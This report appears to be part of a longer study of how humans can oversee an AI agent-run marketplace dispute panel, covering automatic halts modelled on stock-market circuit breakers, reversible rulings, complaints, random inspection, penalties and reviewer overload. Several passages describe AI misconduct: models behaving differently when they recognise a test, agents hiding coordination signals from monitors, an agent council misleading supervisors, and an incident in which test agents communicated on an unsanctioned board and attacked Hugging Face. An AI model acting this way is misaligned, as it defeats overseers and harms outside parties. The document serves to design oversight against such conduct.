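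The supervisors will occasionally need the wider power to rewrite the council's code, as Arbitrum's council did when its timelock was faulty. They could require 15 of 20 signatures for a rewrite and only two for a pause, publish the conditions for a rewrite in advance, and report each use within a day. A smaller group, perhaps five of the twenty, should be able to order a complete shutdown in case the council has misled the other supervisors. To avoid two problems with MakerDAO's shutdown module, those who trigger the shutdown should have to pay for it only if they acted in bad faith, and any attempt to disarm it should be delayed for much longer than the five would need to use it.

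## Automatic halts and reversible decisions at machine speed

A supervisor who can pause the agent panel still has to notice that something is wrong while the panel decides more than 400 disputes an hour. When harm can spread this fast, humans can choose in advance which measurement will trigger a halt, have software monitor that measurement, and reserve the decision to restart. Stock exchanges have the longest experience with automatic halts. Since 1988, US exchanges have used circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Circuit breakers work in practice, but they restrain traders and their programs, not an agent-run body.

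### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. These figures come from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account of the sequence. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000. At that point, buyers' orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

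At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic orders would move the price more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. An auction then set a new price, and trading resumed without any human decision. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

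CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing buyers back and starting the rally. The timing fits, but nobody can know what prices would have done without the pause. According to FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting*, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower. The trouble also moved from futures to shares. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* describes how trading firms' own systems paused in reaction to the fall. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. A marketplace that halted its dispute panel but left its payment software running could have a similar problem.

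In June 2010, regulators responded with halts for individual stocks that moved 10% within five minutes (White & Case, *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility*). These halts began only after an extreme trade had happened, whereas the price bands that replaced them block the trade itself. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012) gives the original bands as 5% either side of a recent price for most large stocks and 10% for most others, with both doubled near the open and close. If buyers' or sellers' offers stay at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The band can therefore stop a single mistyped order without interrupting anyone else. Similarly, the marketplace could hold any award three times larger than usual for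 that kind of dispute, and halt the panel only if such awards kept coming.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without an automatic stop

Knight Capital, a brokerage involved in about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million after a software fault on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to an incomplete update. A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent out orders. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an abandoned function, so on the eighth server it turned that function back on. The old function no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order. While handling 212 orders, it made 4 million trades in 45 minutes and left Knight with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

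Knight's staff had several chances to catch the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff did not usually read messages of that type. Senior staff later saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that gave no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when volume was high. The account holding the positions had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. At that morning's average rate, the positions would have passed the limit in about one second.

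Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so it left the system connected while engineers searched for the cause. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its rule on risk controls for brokers with direct market access. Restoring an earlier version of an agent council's code can also make a fault worse, so supervisors should halt the system first.

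### Choosing what to watch and where to set the limit

The US market-wide circuit breaker stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day when it falls 20%. The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020, once only one second after the market opened. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The working group consisted of the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from trading firms, so it was judging its own members' rules. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that the finance professor Hui Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached those halts. Chen recommends watching for disorderly trading more directly, because prices can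 also fall sharply on bad news.

Knight could have detected its fault by comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. This signal would have been much clearer than a price, and nearly 19,000 executions per customer order would have been unmistakable. The marketplace could similarly stop all payments if the panel issued more awards than there were disputes. That should never happen in normal operation, so the limit can be strict without causing false halts.

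Most faults are less obvious. Suppose buyers normally win half of their disputes, and a fault raises their share to 58%. The panel then orders about 33 wrong refunds an hour. Software checks the buyers' share of wins every hour and halts the panel if that share exceeds a limit. The table assumes that disputes are independent.

| Limit on buyers' share of wins | False halts | Average wrong refunds before the halt |
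|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 180 a year | 37 |
| 57.5% | About 10 a year | 57 |
| 60% | One every five years | 163 |

At $400 a refund, moving the limit from 55% to 57.5% costs about $8,000 more per fault and avoids 170 false halts a year. Supervisors who dealt with a false halt every other day might also start restarting the panel without checking why it halted. False halts would be more common than the table suggests, because real disputes come in clusters. One supplier's outage could produce hundreds of justified refunds in an hour. A competitor could also trip the limit on purpose by filing many strong claims at once. Capping how much any one owner's disputes count towards the hourly figure would make this harder.

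The software that checks whether the conditions for a halt have been met has to be independent of the body it can stop. It also has to keep working at peak volume, which is when Knight's monitor fell behind. The exchanges' working group recommended that a separate organisation run a second calculation of the S&P 500 in case the first failed.

### Does an approaching halt cause a rush?

Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with falling shares. Their sales push the price towards the level that triggers the halt and give others the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, trace the theory to the early 1990s and describe the later evidence as mixed.

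China provides the best-known warning about automatic halts. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities then abandoned it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. However, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% limits.

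American studies disagree too. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility and trading increase as a halt approaches, and reports broadly the same pattern in E-mini data. But research by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts on four days in March 2020. Another study of those days, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found higher volatility immediately after trading resumed but a stabilising effect overall. Markets come close to a limit only on bad days, when volatility would probably rise anyway, so the pattern Chen and colleagues found could have more than one cause. The case against tight limits is stronger than the case against circuit breakers in general, because a tight limit brings ordinary trading close to a halt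 more often.

AI agents could rush to file claims before a halt faster than people can. An agent that sees the buyers' share of wins approaching the 57.5% limit could file its owner's claims within a second, and many agents running on the same model might do so together. The marketplace can reduce the reward for rushing by letting users file claims during a halt and extending any deadline that falls within it. It could also keep the exact limit secret, but honest businesses would find it harder to plan, and each halt would reveal a little more about the limit.

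### Who restarts the system

Trading restarts automatically after five seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes because the pauses are meant to give buyers time to return. But a committee that advised the regulators after the Flash Crash thought five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Waiting doesn't fix a software fault, so if Knight's router had stopped for 15 minutes and then restarted by itself, it would have kept sending wrong orders.

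The agent panel should therefore stay halted until humans restart it. Two supervisors might first have to confirm that they know the cause, then run the previous day's disputes through the repaired panel and compare the results. They could then reopen the panel for small claims first. Similarly, since October 2020, CME has reopened index futures five minutes before shares resume trading after a 15-minute market-wide halt, which gives share traders a price to work from. If the supervisors worked in shifts, a false halt late in the evening would not have to last until morning.

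### Decisions that humans can undo

A fault that raised the buyers' share of wins from 50% to 51% would probably trip none of these limits for a long time, yet it would produce about 100 wrong refunds a day. To correct these, supervisors need to be able to undo decisions after the fact. The marketplace can arrange this in three ways:

- **Provisional effect.** The ruling applies at once, but supervisors can reverse it within a set period, such as seven days.
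- **Delayed settlement.** The money moves later, as with escrow during an appeal. US share trades, for example, normally settle on the next business day.
- **A cancellation window.** The transaction is complete, but a party can withdraw from it. EU shoppers have 14 days to cancel most online purchases without giving a reason.

Even a short delay can help if software uses it to check rulings together. If the panel released its rulings once an hour, with the limit at 55%, software would hold back the first faulty batch about 89% of the time, before anyone had paid a wrong refund. Rulings would take effect half an hour later on average. A refund for a late report can wait an hour more easily than a share trade, for which even a much shorter delay is expensive because prices go out of date. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reviews evidence from Taiwan's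 stock exchange, which used to match orders in batches. Market quality improved overall when the exchange cut the interval from 25 seconds to five, and improved again for smaller companies' shares when it abandoned batches in 2020.

Reversing a decision can also harm people who have relied on it. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled only trades more than 60% away from a reference price. If a share's reference price was $40, a sale at $15 was void but a sale at $17 stood. Someone who had bought at $15 and resold at $30 could have the purchase cancelled but still be bound by the resale. *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the official finding that uncertainty about cancellations can make traders less willing to trade. Cancellation gave Knight little help in 2012, when exchanges voided trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%.

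Sellers in the marketplace bear the same uncertainty on a smaller scale. If supervisors reverse 2% of rulings, the average loss on a $400 award is $8, but a seller who has spent the money may be unable to repay it. The marketplace could let sellers pay slightly more than $8 to make an award final immediately, and cover any reversals itself. Either way, it should publish the grounds and deadline for reversal.

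A decision gets harder to undo as later decisions build on it. If each payment leads to two more within an hour, cancelling the first after six hours would affect 126 later payments. Reversal periods should therefore be short where money moves quickly, or the marketplace should compensate the losing party and let the later payments stand.

Some decisions cannot be undone. Nobody can make a competitor forget a customer list that the panel ordered a seller to disclose, or restore deleted data without a copy. A seller wrongly excluded from an auction cannot bid after it closes. A reversal period doesn't help in these cases, so such decisions belong among the reserved matters. The marketplace can sometimes use a reversible version instead, such as locking data for 30 days before deleting it.

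### When nobody can afford to stop

A full stop protects users only if supervisors are willing to order it. Suppose closing the panel costs users $300,000 a day in frozen payments and lost sales, while a fault costs them $200,000. Supervisors who compare the two figures will leave the faulty panel running. As businesses come to depend more on the panel, supervisors will tolerate larger faults, even though their formal authority to stop it hasn't changed.

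Without a fallback, a three-day closure would leave more than 29,000 cases waiting, even if the twenty supervisors spent all their time on disputes and decided 240 a day.

A standby procedure could make the stop affordable. Suppose fixed rules, such as refunding the buyer when there is no delivery record, can settle 80% of disputes. A hundred trained reviewers on call, working at the supervisors' pace, could decide 1,200 of the remaining 2,000 a day. The supervisors could decide another 240, leaving a backlog of 1,680 after three days. If this procedure cut the cost of closure to $100,000 a day, stopping the panel would become the better choice. The marketplace would have to pay to keep the reviewers trained, and the fixed rules would decide some cases badly.

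The switch may also stop only part of the system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that as agents interact across organisations, controls move beyond the deploying organisation's reach. If other marketplaces automatically copied the panel's suspensions, halting the panel would not restore the sellers' access to those marketplaces. The original marketplace would need agreements with the others that copied suspensions end when it withdraws its own.

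Rehearsals can expose such gaps. US exchanges and the firms that trade on them can test their response to a market-wide halt four times a year, and each exchange must take part at least twice. In 2019, while preparing to rehearse reopening on the day after a 20% fall, the exchanges discovered that their plans differed. They agreed on one procedure in March 2020, the month of the four shorter halts, and tested it successfully that September. If the market had fallen 20% before then, the exchanges could have reopened at different times.

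The marketplace could send 24 randomly chosen disputes a day to its standby procedure, which would take a tenth of the supervisors' hours. This would show whether the instructions work and how long cases take, but not whether the standby can handle a sudden surge of cases. To test that, the supervisors would have to halt the whole panel for a few hours, perhaps once a quarter, and see which businesses could not continue.

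Rehearsals can cause accidents too. After a weekend recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist but did not review its other safeguards against wrong orders, and ten months later it had no automatic stop for the router.

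## Inspection and complaint as ways of overseeing agent bodies

Automatic halts miss small faults, such as the marketplace's panel misreading a clause in a few dozen rulings a day. The supervisors will learn of such a fault only if they find it by reading rulings or if someone harmed by it complains to them.

### Why legislators wait for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named inspection "police-patrol oversight" and complaint "fire-alarm oversight". In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines only a sample of an agency's work, hoping to find and discourage violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, accuse it of violating Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

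The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Its example of a fire alarm is from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general reported long waits for care at some veterans' hospitals and the deaths of patients on the waiting lists. Congress then investigated and passed a law. Looking for trouble is part of an inspector general's job, so this alarm came partly from a patrol.

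McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want to be re-elected have good reasons to wait for complaints. They were replying to the many scholars who had concluded from the shortage of patrols that Congress neglected oversight. McCubbins restates the reasons for waiting in *Abdication or Delegation?*. Legislators who wait save the time they would spend looking for trouble. They also know that the problems they hear about matter to constituents, whereas a patrol may turn up problems no voter cares about, and they can claim credit for fixing them.

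Only the saving in time applies to the marketplace. Its supervisors don't stand for election, and a fault that nobody complains about should matter to them as much as any other.

Later research found more patrolling than this argument might suggest. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, and Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that researchers knew far less about when individual legislators step in than about the procedures that let people complain. McCubbins also reports an objection by Louis Fisher, who counted the legislative vetoes described earlier, that no single member of Congress has much reason to do the work of oversight because all members share the benefits.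 Likewise, twenty supervisors could each leave the inspections to the others unless the marketplace assigns every inspection to a named person.

Agencies also adapt to the procedures meant to control them. The political scientist Rachel Potter argues that agencies use procedural rules to protect the policies they want (described in Magazinnik, 2020, *Introduction to the American Political Process*). An agent council that designed the marketplace's complaint form could do the same by omitting any category for harm caused by the council's own rules.

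### When an overseer can believe a complaint

People who complain may be lying. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models a legislator who must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing its effects. An informant who knows them tells her either that the proposal is better for her than the existing policy or that it is worse. With probability v, an independent source then reveals the truth, and an informant who lied incurs a penalty t. The legislator can also spend resources to investigate for herself before she decides.

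Four conditions help her learn something from the informant:

- **A penalty for lying.** The expected penalty is t × v, so nobody will lie for a smaller gain than that. The legislator can rule out small deceptions, though not large ones.
- **Costly action.** In the model, an agency that pays to make a proposal must want a change big enough to justify the expense. Similarly, someone who spends a week preparing a complaint has probably lost more than a few dollars.
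- **Shared aims.** An informant who wants the same outcome as the legislator has no reason to mislead her.
- **Possible verification.** An informant who expects exposure gains less from lying. A rival with opposite interests can provide the exposure.

Apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. But if all four are missing, the legislator learns nothing. If she also lacks the resources to investigate, delegating a power amounts to giving it away.

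The first and last conditions can partly replace each other. Suppose a false complaint would win a buyer $400, and the marketplace exposes one false complaint in ten before paying. Lying then earns $360 on average, before any penalty, so the penalty has to exceed $3,600 to make lying unprofitable. If software compares every complaint with the delivery log and exposes half of the false ones, a penalty just above $400 is enough.

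Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, put even more weight on verification. They studied elections, in which a challenger has a strong incentive to tell voters about the incumbent's failures. Such alarms can be very informative, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise, the incumbent can dismiss them as fake. Cameron and Gordon also review work on biased informants. The economist Canice Prendergast pointed out that an agency's clients complain when it refuses them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec found a "boy who cried wolf" problem in the courts, where the Supreme Court may stop treating an appeals judge's dissents as a warning if she has extreme views and dissents too often.

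### Complaints about an agent-run body

A complaint helps the marketplace's supervisors only if a fault harms someone who notices the harm, can complain, gains by complaining, and is believed. An agent-run body can make each of these conditions harder to meet.

Some rulings, like the cartel in the earlier example, harm only outsiders. Suppose the panel settles a dispute between two delivery firms by giving one the north of a city and the other the south. Both firms then raise their prices, and neither will complain. Prendergast's point about wrongly granted benefits also applies. If the panel wrongly excuses a seller from a safety check, the seller will keep quiet, and nobody else suffers until a product fails.

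The delivery firms' customers will notice higher prices, but not the ruling that caused them. A supplier whose reliability score the panel has lowered may see only that its orders have stopped. US law addresses this problem by making agencies work publicly. McCubbins describes how the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to announce that they are considering an issue, invite comments, connect their decision to the evidence, and record how each member voted. He argues that this gives people the information they need to raise an alarm at any stage.

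The marketplace could likewise publish every ruling and notify anyone whose score or market access the ruling changes. Few owners would read all their notices, so most would leave that to their agents. An owner would then depend on an agent to report faults, including those the agent had caused.

Even a customer who traced the higher prices to the ruling might have nowhere to complain, because someone who only receives parcels has no account with the marketplace. The complaint channel therefore has to be open to outsiders. Complaints also have to reach a human without passing through the panel or the council, since either could filter out complaints about itself.

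Agents can write complaints as quickly as appeals, which helps when each loss is small. If a faulty rule costs 10,000 buyers $4 each, the total harm is $40,000, but no buyer would spend an hour recovering $4.

But complaints that cost nothing to file are harder to believe. McCubbins observes that taking part in an agency's proceedings is expensive, and that the expense shows how serious a group's interest is. A thousand complaints are not evidence of serious interest if one agent produced them in a minute for free. A seller could have its agents file complaints just to get a competitor investigated.

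Police forces have had a similar problem with burglar alarms. In the early 2000s, several American cities found that at least 96% of their alarm calls were false. *Crying Wolf*, by Blackstone, Hakim and Spiegel, describes the response. Alarm owners typically paid $10 to $50 a year for a permit and were fined for false alarms after the third in a year. Some forces stopped responding to owners with repeated false alarms.

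The marketplace could record complaints by owner, allow each owner a few unfounded ones, and charge for any more, as with fees for appeals. Ignoring owners who repeatedly file unfounded complaints would be more dangerous, because a competitor could more safely cheat a seller whose complaints were being ignored. Supervisors would still need to check a random few of those complaints.

The supervisors must also use complaints against the panel carefully. In *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, Prendergast warns that outside monitoring can make officials worry excessively about being investigated. If the supervisors retrained the panel whenever complaints rose, it might learn to favour whichever party complains most. They should count only complaints that turned out to be justified.

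### What random inspection finds

Inspection does not depend on anyone's complaint, so it can reach rulings that satisfied both parties. Its weakness is the small share of rulings that people have time to read. If supervisors inspect a share q of the rulings at random and recognise a share r of the faults they see, the chance of catching a fault at least once in n repetitions is

1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ

Suppose inspectors check 1% of rulings and recognise 80% of the faults in them. The chance of catching any one faulty ruling is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8%. If a fault is repeated in 100 rulings, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. The table keeps the 80% recognition rate and assumes each inspection takes half an hour.

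| Share of rulings inspected | Supervisors' hours a day | Fault occurs once | Fault occurs 100 times | Fault occurs 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.08% | 8% | 55% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.8% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 250 | 4% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Inspecting 1% of the panel's rulings would take more than half of the 91 hours a day that the supervisors have left after reading the council's rule changes. At that rate, the panel would issue an average of 125 faulty rulings before a supervisor recognised one. If each wrongly awarded $400, the total would be $50,000. If a fault affected 100 rulings a day, supervisors would have an 80% chance of finding it within two days and a 96% chance within four. Random inspection therefore works reasonably well for finding systematic errors but poorly for isolated ones.

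The calculation assumes that a reviewer who misses a fault once might still recognise it the next time. Tired reviewers would recognise fewer faults, but a shared misunderstanding does more damage. Suppose the supervisors always recognise four out of five kinds of fault and always miss the fifth, perhaps because they misread the same clause as the panel. The chance of catching a fault of unknown kind in 100 repetitions falls slightly, to 51%, but it cannot rise above 80%, however many rulings they inspect. Some inspections should therefore go to people who did not train with the others, such as lawyers from outside the marketplace.

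The panel must also be unable to tell which rulings the supervisors will read. *Institutional AI*, by Pierucci and colleagues, cites evidence that language models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Software that the panel cannot inspect should select rulings for review only after they are final.

Other faults cannot be seen in any single ruling. The same paper discusses agents that send one another hidden signals through prices, timing or product descriptions, which look harmless to a monitor. An inspector who reads one price at a time would find nothing wrong. To find such a pattern, the supervisors would sometimes have to pick two sellers at random and read the whole history of their dealings.

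### Penalties for violations that are rarely caught

Inspection can also discourage violations, but only if the penalty makes up for the low chance of detection. Suppose an agent gains G by breaking a rule. If the supervisors catch it, they take back the gain and impose a further penalty F. With a 0.8% chance of detection, the violation is unprofitable only if

0.008 × F > 0.992 × G

F therefore has to be about 124 times G. An agent that cheated a buyer out of $400 would have to face a penalty of $49,600. Inspecting 5% of rulings would reduce the multiple to 24, but would take more than twice the hours the supervisors have.

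A much smaller penalty can deter repeated violations if one discovery leads supervisors to all the others. An agent that cheats 100 buyers of $400 each gains $40,000 and has a 55% chance of being caught at least once. If supervisors trace every case and recover the $40,000, an additional penalty of about $32,500 is enough to deter the agent. The marketplace therefore gains more from good records, which let supervisors search for similar cases, than from a very large fine for each violation.

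It is less clear who should pay. An AI agent has no money except what its owner gives it, so its owner would have to pay the fine. That gives owners a reason to choose their agents carefully and monitor them. But a $49,600 fine for one $400 violation the owner knew nothing about might drive honest businesses away. A dishonest owner could trade through a company with no assets and lose only the deposit. With a $2,000 deposit, the detection rate would have to reach about 17% to deter a $400 violation, which means inspecting more than a fifth of all rulings.

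If the panel itself breaks the rules, a fine achieves even less, because the marketplace runs the panel and would be paying itself. The marketplace would do better to compensate the victims, as with wrongful suspensions.

Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. The deterrence formula assumes that a violator weighs gains against expected penalties. Some agents may weigh them because of their training or instructions, but others may break a rule by mistake or while pursuing a goal to which money is irrelevant. The supervisors can prevent further violations by withdrawing such an agent's permissions or replacing the model, but this may do nothing to discourage the first violation.

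### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026, involving agents in a test rather than a governance body, showed how a complaint can reveal what a developer has missed. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. These findings come from the *Brief independent investigation* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

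The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to agents in its own test four days later, on 20 July.

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to raise an alarm because it is a technology company that could recognise an intrusion, it had users to warn, and people had reason to believe it. A small business might not have noticed anything. Hugging Face's warning was credible, but for a week after the attack ended nobody had established whose agents were responsible. An agent-run body should keep records that let its supervisors identify, within hours, which agents caused a reported harm.

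Random inspection might have worked faster, but only if it covered the right records. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. A sample of one in 1,000 would have contained about 70 of them, and any one would have revealed that the agents were not isolated. But an inspector who sampled only the agents' authorised work would have missed them all, because the board was unauthorised. Inspectors therefore also have to check network traffic, storage and spending, where unexpected activity leaves traces.

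### How complaints and inspections combine

Complaints and inspections miss different faults, as some examples from the marketplace show.

| Fault | Would complaints reveal it? | Would random inspection of 1% of rulings reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The panel wrongly suspends one seller | Yes, the seller notices at once | Almost certainly not |
| The panel misreads a clause in hundreds of rulings | Probably, if the losers understand the mistake | Probably, after about 125 rulings |
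| A ruling lets two firms divide their customers | Only if the customers learn of it | Only if it is in the sample and the inspector considers outsiders |
| Agents coordinate on an unauthorised channel | Only once they harm someone who notices | No, unless inspectors look beyond the rulings |

Supervisors can use complaints to decide where to inspect. Suppose several sellers complain about the same time-zone clause, and the panel has in fact misread it in 20% of the rulings that depend on it. Supervisors who read ten of those rulings, chosen at random, have an 83% chance of recognising at least one mistake. That takes five hours, compared with the 50 hours a day they spend on general inspection. They don't have to believe the sellers, because they can check the rulings themselves. A seller who wants its own ruling changed would still have to appeal.

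Inspections, in turn, make complaints more reliable. If the supervisors thoroughly investigate a random share of complaints, any owner who lies risks being caught. The chance of being caught is v in Lupia and McCubbins's model. The share can be small if the penalty is large enough and the owner has left a deposit to cover it.

Random inspections can also measure how many faults the complaint system misses. Supervisors who inspect 100 rulings a day will read 700 in a week. If they find 14 faulty ones and only four of those had led to a complaint, most faults are going unreported. They can then check what kinds of ruling the other ten were. If most were settlements between sellers, the supervisors should inspect more of those and notify the affected buyers directly. They would need several weeks of results before relying on the pattern, since 14 faults are too few to show whether a group of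 victims is not complaining or the pattern is due to chance.

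## Reviewer workload and the decline of sign-off into rubber-stamping

Complaints and inspections both end with a person reading a ruling. The calculations so far depend on this person having time to read it and usually recognising a fault. A heavy workload puts both in doubt. Supervisors who fall behind may start rubber-stamping, which means approving rulings without the scrutiny that could have led them to refuse. Every ruling still carries a human signature, so supervisors keep their formal authority, but the agents effectively decide the outcome.

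### Dividing up the day

The table shows how many of the panel's 10,000 daily rulings the twenty supervisors could review if they spent all of their combined 7,200 minutes a day on this work.

| Time per ruling | Rulings covered | Share of the day's rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 43 seconds | 10,000 | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 1,440 | 14.4% |
| 20 minutes | 360 | 3.6% |
| 1 hour | 120 | 1.2% |

Adults read about 240 words a minute, so in 43 seconds a supervisor can read about 170 words, little more than the panel's conclusion. Reviewing every ruling for 20 minutes would require about 556 supervisors. If the twenty supervisors also spent an hour on each of the council's rule changes, they could give 20 minutes to only 2.7% of rulings.

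Supervisors who sign everything produce 10,000 signatures a day, compared with 360 for supervisors who read carefully. An owner or regulator who counts signatures will think the first group is doing more, even though its members cannot have read what they signed.

### Why queues grow before the day is full

Suppose the marketplace sends its supervisors only 360 selected rulings a day, exactly as many as they have time to review. A long backlog would still build up, because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others.

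In the simplest queue model, cases arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in order. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

T = s / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average handling time, and ρ is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that incoming cases need. For a reviewer who handles three cases an hour, s is 20 minutes. At 80% load, T is 20/0.2, or 100 minutes. At 95% it is 20/0.05, or 400 minutes, which is longer than a supervisor's six-hour day. A reviewer with little spare time needs many hours to clear the backlog from one busy hour, and cannot save up idle minutes from a quiet spell.

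The last column of the table shows the result if the same cases arrive but the reviewer spends 15 minutes on each instead of 20.

| Load at 20 minutes a case | Average time to a decision | The same, at 15 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 80% | 1.7 hours | 38 minutes |
| 90% | 3.3 hours | 46 minutes |
| 95% | 6.7 hours | 52 minutes |
| 99% | 33 hours | 58 minutes |

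Busier reviewers are more tempted to hurry. For a reviewer at 95% load, spending five minutes less on each case cuts the average time to a decision from nearly seven hours to under one. Users immediately stop complaining about delays, but the faults the reviewer now misses may go unnoticed for weeks.

If all twenty supervisors took cases from a shared queue, the wait would be shorter and the average time at 95% load would be about 35 minutes, because one difficult case would no longer hold up all the cases behind it. But no arrangement of queues helps once the load passes 100%. Reviewing all 10,000 rulings for 20 minutes each would take almost 28 times the hours the supervisors have. Reid and colleagues list such saturation among the failures of multi-agent systems that can remove human control.

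### Why careful people approve mistakes

People miss faults even when they have enough time. Psychologists have studied three causes that could affect the supervisors: trust in the machine's answer, the rarity of faults, and fatigue.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, these students noticed it about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed was wrong, most students followed the recommendation anyway.

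Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. A supervisor who starts from the panel's ruling is in a similar position.

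The second cause is that reviewers seldom find a problem, and people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. Wolfe's group later found that people searching images of packed bags still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Reading a dispute is not visual search, so the miss rates may not carry over. But the supervisors would face the same problem, and it would get worse as the panel improved because faults would be rarer.

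In 1948, Norman Mackworth described an experiment in which people watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Most of the decline came early, so fatigue may reduce a supervisor's attention well before the end of a six-hour day.

These causes can operate together, but different things make each one worse. Fatigue and excessive trust in the panel can each affect a supervisor without the other. A longer time limit for each case would help with haste, but faults would be just as rare.

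### How people approve the actions of AI agents

Most of the evidence on how people review AI agents at high volume comes from coding agents. These systems are in real use, but their users usually approve single actions on their own computers, not rulings that bind others. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%.

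Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, as reported by The Decoder, found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

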